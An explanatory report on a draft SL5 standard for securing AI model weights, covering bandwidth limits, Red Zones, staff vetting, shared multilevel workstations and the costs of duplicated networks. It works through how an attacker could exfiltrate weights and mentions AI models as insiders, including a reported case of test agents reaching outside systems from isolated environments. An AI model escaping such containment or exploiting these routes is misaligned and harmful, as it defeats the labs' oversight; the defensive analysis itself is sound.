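At 50 tokens per second for each answer, the slowest link can carry 500 answers at once. That would probably be enough for a research team that asks questions, but the draft is mainly for labs that are close to automating their AI research. Suppose such a lab runs 10,000 AI agents, each producing 50 tokens per second. Their output would need 20 Mbit/s, and at that speed an attacker could copy a terabyte in under five days. If the lab deleted the reasoning and sent out only one token in 20, it could go back to the 1 Mbit/s link.

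An attacker can also shorten the theft by storing each weight less precisely, and the model usually still works. At a quarter of the original size, copying the weights takes 23 days instead of 93. If the lab keeps the same model in four enclaves, each with its own link, an attacker who controls all four can save the same time by copying a quarter from each.

These times apply only if the attacker uses the whole link, which would block the lab's own work and probably attract attention. If he can hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic, a terabyte takes about 25 years to send over a 1 Mbit/s link. The limit therefore works best when the lab also watches its traffic closely, as the draft recommends. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate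 use.

The limit does not protect small secrets, because at 1 Mbit/s a 3-kilobyte file of code takes only about 24 milliseconds to leave the network. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of a lab's research methods. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect these methods and the model's outputs, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model.

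The limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites must regularly exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. A link that can send one terabyte a day, about 93 Mbit/s, would also let an attacker copy weights of that size in a day. The draft therefore requires staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks, a practice known as "sneakernet" that defense agencies have tried to get rid of. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that sites could train with one exchange by disk each day, but accept that the rule may make training at several sites impractical.

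### Working under the draft's rules

The ban on interactive coding would probably change researchers' habits the most. When a program crashes today, a researcher can typically open a session on the machine that holds the model, inspect its memory and try a fix within seconds. In a Weight Enclave, she instead has to reproduce the problem on the SL5 Network, perhaps with a less sensitive model, change the program, and send it through testing and signing again. If testing and signing take two hours, she gets about four attempts in a working day.

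At least two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices, and the rooms have no cameras, microphones or video conferencing. Two people must approve operations on the weights, including at least one designated custodian of the weights.

Only people with the highest of five "sensitivity levels", the draft's private substitute for clearances, may be in a Red Zone without an escort. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so this rule affects far more people than the few who manage the weights. If 20 members of a 100-person research team hold the top level, the other 80 need one of the 20 to escort them whenever they work on the network. The rule resembles system high operation on a defense network.

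But a lab cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Under the draft, staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and at the higher levels the lab also interviews them and their references. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state and suggest that labs may need the government's help. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that labs employ many foreign technical staff whom they cannot replace.

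She also said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would reduce productivity too much. Her view conflicts with that of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who make compartmentalization the main principle for protecting research methods. They accept that protection against the strongest states would restrict remote work, travel and communication, and they leave each lab to decide which methods are worth those restrictions.

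### Serving customers

The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible systems, so a lab could not use it to sell access to a protected model. If the lab put a second copy on an Internet-connected network, an attacker would steal that copy instead. The lab would have to keep its protected models for internal use and sell access to less sensitive ones. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to become more acceptable, because they think the most advanced models will earn more by speeding up a lab's own research than by serving customers.

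RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way to run trained models at SL5 for a small group of users. The design divides the data center into strictly separate parts connected by one-way data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. In principle, questions could enter through one diode and answers leave through another. RAND says operators could build such a center today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it concluded that SL5 was out of reach.

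The two conclusions are about different tasks, though. A center that only runs finished models can keep its software fixed and its connections few, while researchers who develop models need to change their code every day. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and trials. It has not yet demonstrated one, and it proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

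### Could one workstation serve both sides?

A researcher who reads papers on the web and runs experiments on the SL5 Network would need two computers, and under the draft's rules they would be in different rooms. A workstation like NetTop or SecureView could give her one virtual machine (VM) for the Internet and one for the SL5 Network.

A researcher who could look things up without leaving a Red Zone would save time and might take fewer risks. Researchers search constantly, and if they have to leave each time, some will print papers in bulk, rely on memory or carry files on disks. Malware reached Central Command's classified networks on portable storage devices in 2008.

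Governments have also used this technology for a long time. SecureView now routinely runs the Unclassified and Secret networks side by side, and the draft relies on VMs to contain experiments written by AI models. Even if an attacker escaped from the Internet VM into the SL5 Network, the speed limit would slow any theft of weights from an enclave.

However, the government approved these workstations under conditions that a lab could not meet. The first approved NetTop connected only adjacent security levels, and its users had clearance for the higher one. A lab's workstation would connect the open Internet to a network one step away from the weights, for users who had passed only private background checks. NetTop's designers also did not try to stop malicious insiders, who are a major concern for labs. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip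 design.

Every shared workstation would also connect the Internet to the SL5 Network, so a lab with 1,000 of them would have 1,000 places where one hypervisor flaw could defeat the separation. RAND's advice for SL4 already rules this out, since a lab at that level should no longer trust general-purpose hardware or software at the points its security depends on.

AI models make the problem worse. Thiergart argued that labs should treat them as a new kind of insider, able to act on a scale no human insider could match. The draft covers this threat only through its general defenses and leaves specific measures to later versions. A hostile model that took over the researcher's SL5 VM would be on the same computer as an Internet connection, and such models are good at finding software flaws. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems from environments meant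 to isolate them (Ondrejka, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, 2026).

The speed limit protects only the weights. The researcher's SL5 VM would also contain code, experiment results and notes that an attacker could copy in seconds. Using two separate computers on one desk would remove the risk posed by the hypervisor, but a dishonest researcher could still retype a secret from one to the other. The draft makes this harder by putting Internet access in a different room from the protected data.

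A one-way window like Starlight would not solve the problem, because the researcher's keystrokes would still go to the Internet side. She could type a secret into a search box, or reveal what the lab was working on through an ordinary search. A safer option is to keep a screened library of papers and software documentation inside the SL5 Network. The library would always be slightly out of date, and staff would still have to go to a Black Zone for anything it lacked.

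A shared workstation is therefore poorly suited to separating an SL5 Network from the Internet, but it could help elsewhere. In a lab still working towards SL3, a researcher may use the same laptop for e-mail and sensitive research, and moving the two into separate VMs would make theft harder. Inside an SL5 Network, a workstation could run one VM for each research project. If the hypervisor failed, an attacker would reach another project but not the Internet. Sharing workstations in this way might make compartments cheap enough to answer part of Thiergart's objection.

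### Where labs stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, while a few might have adopted some SL4 measures and others were well behind. This was her own judgment, because labs had not stated their levels publicly. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected labs to confine them increasingly to data centers. A lab whose researchers do this has not finished an early step in RAND's scheme, which is to move every copy of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems.

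The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, likewise states that the best current practice at leading labs does not reach SL5. The Task Force expects labs to automate AI research before they reach that level unless they change course. It has a reason to stress the gap because it exists to promote SL5, but its members include people who run security at the labs. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief for their contributions, but note that neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

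Labs can start on the lower levels at once. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against criminals and insiders, designed so that a lab could put them in place within six to 12 months. A lab that started when the list was published in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. Red Zones and new accelerator chips take years, so a lab that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to order them before it finished SL3.

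## What does a separate network per level cost?

An agency with a separate network for each level pays several times for much of its office and data center equipment. A shared workstation removes the extra PCs, but the agency still has to run the separate networks. Most public estimates of the savings come from companies that sell these workstations or parts of them. Government reports give the price of some whole networks but don't isolate the cost of keeping levels apart. For an AI lab, the largest costs are likely to be accelerators and slower research.

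### What an agency buys more than once

| Duplicated item | What it grows with | With one shared workstation per user |
|---|---|---|
| PCs | Users × networks | One PC per user |
| Software licences | Users × networks | Mostly remain, because each virtual machine (VM) runs its own software |
| Cabling and sockets | Users × networks | Fall only if all traffic shares one cable |
| Switches, routers and printers | Sites × networks | Mostly remain |
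| Servers, storage and backups | Networks | Remain |
| Administrators | Networks and PCs | Fewer PCs to repair, but the same number of networks to run |
| Accreditation | Networks | Remains, and the workstation needs its own |
| Floor space, power and cooling | Equipment | Fall at the desk, not in the data center |
| Users' time | Switches between networks | Falls |

Some of these costs hardly depend on how many people use the network. Suppose the servers, administrators and accreditation for one network cost $5 million a year. That is $500 per user with 10,000 users and $50,000 per user with 100. A small network for the most sensitive work is therefore expensive per person.

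Everfox's *5 Reasons Intelligence and Defense Personnel Should Change the Way They Work* describes an organization that had 8,300 desktops and over 500 printers for 2,000 users, or about four desktops per user. Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, doesn't name the organization. It claims that sharing printers between networks can remove more than 60% of them.

It also mentions the cost of escorts. Technicians who maintain equipment on a lower network may not have clearance for the room it is in, so IT staff have to escort them. For a two-hour repair, the agency pays for two hours of the technician's time and two of the escort's.

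Moving the PCs out of the office doesn't reduce their number. According to *Government Security* by ClearCube, which sold the equipment, an Air Force unit gave every employee five computers on five networks and kept the computers in data center racks. This cleared the desks, but the unit still had to buy and power five computers per person. Forcepoint's *Intelligence Community (IC)*, also a seller's case study, lists floor space, power and cooling among an intelligence customer's problems.

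### The SecureView cost study

In January 2013 Intel distributed a white paper on SecureView by Ryan Durante and John Woodruff of the Air Force Research Laboratory. They estimated that for 10,000 users over four years, SecureView would save up to $63.53 million compared with giving each user three PCs, or up to $6,353 per user (about $1,590 a year). Compared with another layout, it would save up to $73.79 million. FedScoop's *Government/Industry Collaboration Delivers Improved Levels of Security, Performance, and Cost Savings* gives the saving more loosely as "tens of millions of dollars" for every 10,000 users.

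The Air Force Research Laboratory listed the costs that the analysis counted in its October 2013 briefing:

- PCs, servers, network equipment and other hardware over a whole upgrade cycle
- preparing, installing and managing the systems
- power
- the time analysts lose when desktops that run on servers are slow

According to the briefing, SecureView would cost up to 67% less than separate equipment for each network ("single-domain architectures") and 45% less than thin clients that can reach several networks.

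The dollar figures fit these percentages only if both are savings over separate equipment. If $73.79 million is the 67% saving, SecureView costs about $36 million, the layout it is compared with about $110 million, and three PCs per user about $100 million. If $73.79 million were instead the 45% saving over shared thin clients, SecureView would cost about $90 million and save only 41% over three PCs per user, far below 67%.

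The second layout therefore probably has a separate set of servers and terminals for each network. This could cost more than three PCs because the agency has to buy powerful servers as well as the terminals. The study also counts analysts' waiting time as a cost of server-based layouts, and this waiting doesn't arise when the desktop runs on a local PC.

The difference between the two savings is $10.26 million, or about $257 per user a year. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, that equals just over four hours of waiting a year, or about one minute per working day. A small change in the assumed delay could therefore reverse the ranking of the two layouts.

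### Where the savings come from

Hardware seems to explain only about a fifth of the $6,353. The laboratory priced a suitable PC at $795, before options, and the hypervisor licence at $249, which Citrix listed at $610. Support cost as little as $25 per seat in large quantities. If that fee was annual, a SecureView seat cost 795 + 249 + 4 × 25 = $1,144 over four years. Three PCs cost $2,385, so the saving was $1,241 per user. Extra memory for the VMs would reduce the saving.

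Power doesn't account for much of the rest. If each PC uses 100 watts day and night and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, removing two PCs saves about $210 a year, and perhaps as much again in cooling. The remaining $860 or so of the annual saving would have to come mainly from support staff and network equipment.

The labor saving is harder to check. SecureView still runs a separate copy of Windows for each network, and administrators have to patch every copy. They save time only if three VMs take much less work than three PCs. The laboratory offered a server that could install and upgrade VMs centrally, but agencies can also buy central management tools for ordinary PCs.

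The saving also depends on how many PCs the workstation replaces. Removing two PCs per user saves $1,590 a year, or about $794 per PC. Under NSA's first approval of NetTop, an analyst with three networks still needed a separate Unclassified PC, so her agency would save half as much. For an analyst with six networks, the agency would save about $3,970 a year if the workstation were approved for all six.

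The government also pays to develop and maintain SecureView. The $99.6 million that the Air Force committed between 2019 and January 2025 is roughly $18 million a year, or more than $1,100 a year for each of the 16,000 users that Wetsig reported in 2022. The contract probably covered new development as well as upkeep, so supporting an existing user probably cost less. But if Durante and Woodruff left out such costs, the net saving is much smaller than they estimated.

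### Who was behind the estimate

The authors worked for the government, but the savings slide in the laboratory's briefing is labeled "Summary by Intel", so Intel seems to have supplied the analysis, or at least the summary. Intel and Citrix both sold parts of SecureView and stood to gain if agencies accepted the figures. Assured Information Security, SecureView's main contractor, claims in a product sheet that the system has lower lifecycle costs than any other multi-level system on the market. The product sheet uses the white paper as a source, so it repeats the same estimate.

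Intel had paid for similar comparisons before. In *Total cost of ownership analysis for various computing models* (2007), the testing firm Principled Technologies measured how quickly office programs responded on PCs and on thin clients. The SecureView study seems to have drawn on the firm's cost calculator and laboratory tests.

Principled Technologies concluded in the accompanying report, *Total cost of ownership for various computing models*, that well-managed PCs gave office workers more benefit at lower cost, and that Intel's vPro extended the advantage. But it made an exception for places where security or central management "vastly dominate other factors", which describes many classified offices.

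Microsoft's *VDI TCO Whitepaper for Office Workers* also reports little saving from moving desktops to servers. The move redistributes IT labor but leaves the total almost the same. The paper also reports complaints from users who had moved from a well-managed PC. These findings support the SecureView study's unfavorable assessment of server-based desktops, though Microsoft had its own interest in ordinary PCs. Office workers also usually have only one network, so the paper doesn't show how the cost changes when each person needs three desktops.

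Michael Mestrovich, a senior technology officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in Intel's *Improving Security and Productivity with Commercial, Off-the-Shelf (COTS) PCs* (2010) that thin clients had failed to support modern multimedia applications. He expected virtualization on PCs to combine the power of a PC with easier management. Intel published his remarks as a success story during the first year of the agency's program, so they don't show whether the program saved money.

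### Official figures for whole networks

GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 34 networks at nine agencies in *Major Federal Networks That Support Homeland Security Functions* (2004), 32 of them already operating. Eight of the 32 were unclassified, 17 were "sensitive but unclassified", five were Secret and two were Top Secret. The networks for which GAO had cost data totaled about $1 billion a year. GAO excluded classified networks that the government doesn't acknowledge, and it couldn't be sure that the agencies had listed all the others.

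The $1 billion includes more than the cost of separation, since an agency that put all its data on one multilevel network would still need cables, servers and administrators. Security levels are also only part of the reason there were 34 networks, since 21 of them served a single agency.

Route Fifty's *Despite spending, info-sharing networks are lacking* (2007) gives similar evidence for two departments, one of them Homeland Security, that had 17 networks: two Top Secret, two Secret, 12 sensitive but unclassified and one unclassified. One network per level would have required only four, so the other 13 had some other purpose or served a different group. Merging two Secret networks would not require a multilevel workstation.

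The Department of Homeland Security tried to merge some of its classified networks, but the project duplicated SIPRNet, the Defense Department's existing network for Secret data. Homeland Security officials believed that the Defense Department would end their access to SIPRNet by December 31, 2004, and gave themselves nine months to build a replacement. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS' Efforts to Develop the Homeland Secure Data Network* (2005) reports a planned cost of $337 million for 600 sites, or about $560,000 per site. In an earlier plan, the Customs Service had estimated $60 million for 128 sites, or about $470,000 per site.

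Besides cables, the plans for the new network included separate data centers, secure e-mail, data mining and tools for intelligence analysis. The last phase would add Top Secret data. An agency that opens a new network often has to duplicate such services before people can do useful work on it.

The agency also has to find out again what its users need and test the new system's security. Homeland Security ran short of time for both. Its planning team met twice before the contract was awarded, compared with 13 meetings for the Customs network. Of the 18 team members the inspector general interviewed, five said they had not helped define what users needed. A month before the planned start, essential security tests were still unfinished.

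Biesecker, in *Northrop Grumman Nabs Potential $1.1 Billion Award For DHS Classified Networks*, reported a later order worth up to $1.1 billion over seven years, which gives an idea of the running costs. Northrop Grumman would keep running the Secret network, which other agencies also used, and add one for Top Secret data. The first year was worth $60 million. The average would be $157 million a year if the government spent the full $1.1 billion, which is a ceiling.

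By comparison, the highest SecureView saving over three PCs is about $16 million a year for 10,000 users. The number of people on the Homeland Security networks isn't public, so the two figures can't be compared per person. But most of the $60 million pays for things that are still needed with a shared workstation.

### One copy of a model per network

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has started to pay for this kind of duplication in its AI models. According to *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), its computing center runs open-weight models, which anyone may download, on its own hardware and offers them free in two unclassified zones and in its classified facility. Each user also has a budget of $500 a year for leading commercial models that run elsewhere, but may use them only for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below Confidential.

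A program on the classified side can't send a query to a server on the unclassified side, because the query may be classified. The classified side therefore needs at least one copy of the model and the hardware to run it. Storing the copy is cheap, but unlike the duplicated files in the earlier storage example, a model also needs expensive accelerators, which have to hold the weights in memory even when nobody is using the model.

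Suppose a model needs a server with eight accelerators, and that server can answer 500 requests at once. Three networks have peaks of 300, 50 and 10 requests. One server could handle all 360, but separate networks need three servers, with 24 accelerators in total. The smallest network would use only 2% of its server's capacity at its peak.

Livermore's users need more than the model. Westlund also lists prebuilt software for training, searchable document stores, coding assistants, and services that let AI agents find approved data. To give users on the classified side the same tools, the center must install and update each of them there too.

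Livermore takes little risk by copying open-weight models, because a thief could download them anyway. A company that put a closed model on a classified network would have to trust the agency to protect the weights. An AI lab has the same problem internally. Each extra copy of its protected weights is another target, so the lab would rather have few copies, but users on each separate network need their own.

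### A lab's bill

A lab that followed the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would have to duplicate more than a typical office does.

**Accelerators.** The lab needs accelerators on both networks. Those in a Weight Enclave also need shielded racks that meet an NSA specification. The lab has to check hardware on the isolated network for counterfeits and tampering, assess its suppliers continuously and, where it can, buy from more than one. An accelerator there may therefore cost more than the same chip elsewhere.

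**Package mirrors.** AI researchers build their programs from open-source packages, which they normally download in seconds. On an isolated network, the lab has to keep its own copies, called a mirror, and screen each new version before it enters. If the mirror holds 2,000 packages that each get one update a month, and filters flag 1% of the updates, staff have to review 20 a month. At two hours each, the reviews take one person a week every month.

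**Code repositories.** Some code is useful on both networks, so the lab keeps two copies. Fixes can move from the ordinary network to the isolated one after screening, but fixes written on the isolated network are harder to move out because they may reveal a research method. Over time the copies diverge, and programmers may have to solve the same problem twice.

The isolated network needs its own **build systems**, the machines that turn source code into programs, test them and sign them. An attacker who controlled these machines could get malicious code approved for a Weight Enclave, so the lab can't save money by sharing them with the ordinary network.

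**Logging.** Security staff need records of what each machine does, but the records can contain secrets, so they have to stay on the isolated network. If 10,000 machines each produce one kilobyte of records a second, that is 864 GB a day, or about 315 TB a year. The lab also needs people with the right vetting to read the records.

**Identity services.** These systems check who is logging in and what they may use. Livermore built one called Wormhole that connects the login systems of different networks, so users can reach their programs across a network boundary. An isolated network has no such connection, so the lab has to run a second identity service there. When someone leaves, administrators have to close their accounts in both services.

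**Secure rooms** need conditioned power and protected cables between nearby buildings, as well as shielding and guarded entrances. Under the draft's two-person rule, a room in use day and night takes 2 × 168 = 336 person-hours a week, the working time of more than eight full-time staff. Researchers can do their own work while they are there, though.

**Vetted staff.** The lab has to vet its staff, monitor them after they pass, and deal with the legal problems this raises. Suppose a researcher costs the lab $400,000 a year in total, and vetting takes three months. If 100 new researchers had nothing else to do in that time, the lab would lose $10 million. It would lose much less if they could start on less sensitive work.

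**Slower experiments.** Researchers lose time waiting for a package, a signature or an escort. If 200 researchers each lose 10% of their time, the lab loses the equivalent of 20 people, or $8 million a year at the same rate. The delay may matter more than the salaries. A lab close to automating its research would want to run many short experiments, and each wait delays later experiments that depend on the result.

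### The cost of splitting the accelerators

A lab needs spare accelerators because demand varies from day to day. Two separate networks can't share spares, so together they need more than a single network would.

Suppose two workloads each need 100 units of computing on average, with a standard deviation (how far demand usually strays from its average) of 20. The lab wants enough capacity to cover demand up to two standard deviations above the average, which would suffice about 98% of the time if demand follows a bell curve.

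On separate networks, each workload needs 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 units, so the lab buys 280. If the workloads share one network and vary independently, a peak in one often coincides with an ordinary day in the other. The standard deviation of the total is √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3, so the lab needs 200 + 2 × 28.3, or about 257 units. Separate networks therefore require about 9% more units than a shared one.

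By the same calculation, n independent workloads, each with average m and standard deviation s, need n(m + 2s) units on separate fleets and nm + 2s√n on a shared fleet.

| Workloads | Separate fleets | One shared fleet | Extra with separate fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 | 257 | 9% |
| 3 | 420 | 369 | 14% |
| 4 | 560 | 480 | 17% |

The loss is larger when demand varies more. With a standard deviation of 50 instead of 20, two separate fleets need 400 units, 17% more than the roughly 341 a shared fleet needs. The loss is smaller when the workloads rise and fall together, as they might before a major release. With a correlation of 0.5 in the original example, the extra capacity falls to about 4%, and it would be zero if the two workloads always peaked together.

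A lab often buys all the accelerators it can get and makes people wait for them. The loss from splitting them between networks then appears as jobs queuing on one network while chips sit idle on the other. The lab can fill the idle chips with low-priority work, but only work allowed on that network.

The isolated network can in principle accept less sensitive work from the ordinary one, just as a Secret network can store Unclassified files. But the results are then on the isolated network. If the lab trained a small model for customers there, it would have to move the weights out through a boundary it built to keep weights in. Spare chips on the ordinary network can't run protected models.

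Moving chips to the isolated network is slow. Staff would have to disconnect them, clear their memory and check them for tampering before reconnecting them there. The lab would also need racks and power ready for them. Moving chips could help when demand changes over months, but not with daily peaks.

### What a shared workstation would save a lab

A shared workstation does not reduce these costs. Suppose a lab gives 1,000 researchers who need both networks one PC each instead of two. At the SecureView study's rate of about $794 a year per PC, the lab would save about $800,000 a year, or $3.2 million over four years. If one shared fleet of accelerators would cost $1 billion, the 9% pooling loss alone would be about $91 million. The lab would also still need two sets of servers, repositories and identity services, and the people to run them.

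The time researchers save could be worth more to the lab than the savings on PCs. If a researcher could look things up online without leaving the secure room, she might save ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is roughly $8,300 per researcher and $8.3 million for all 1,000, ten times the savings on PCs. The draft standard's rules on rooms don't allow a workstation that makes this possible. A screened library inside the isolated network could save part of that time, but the lab would have one more service to maintain.
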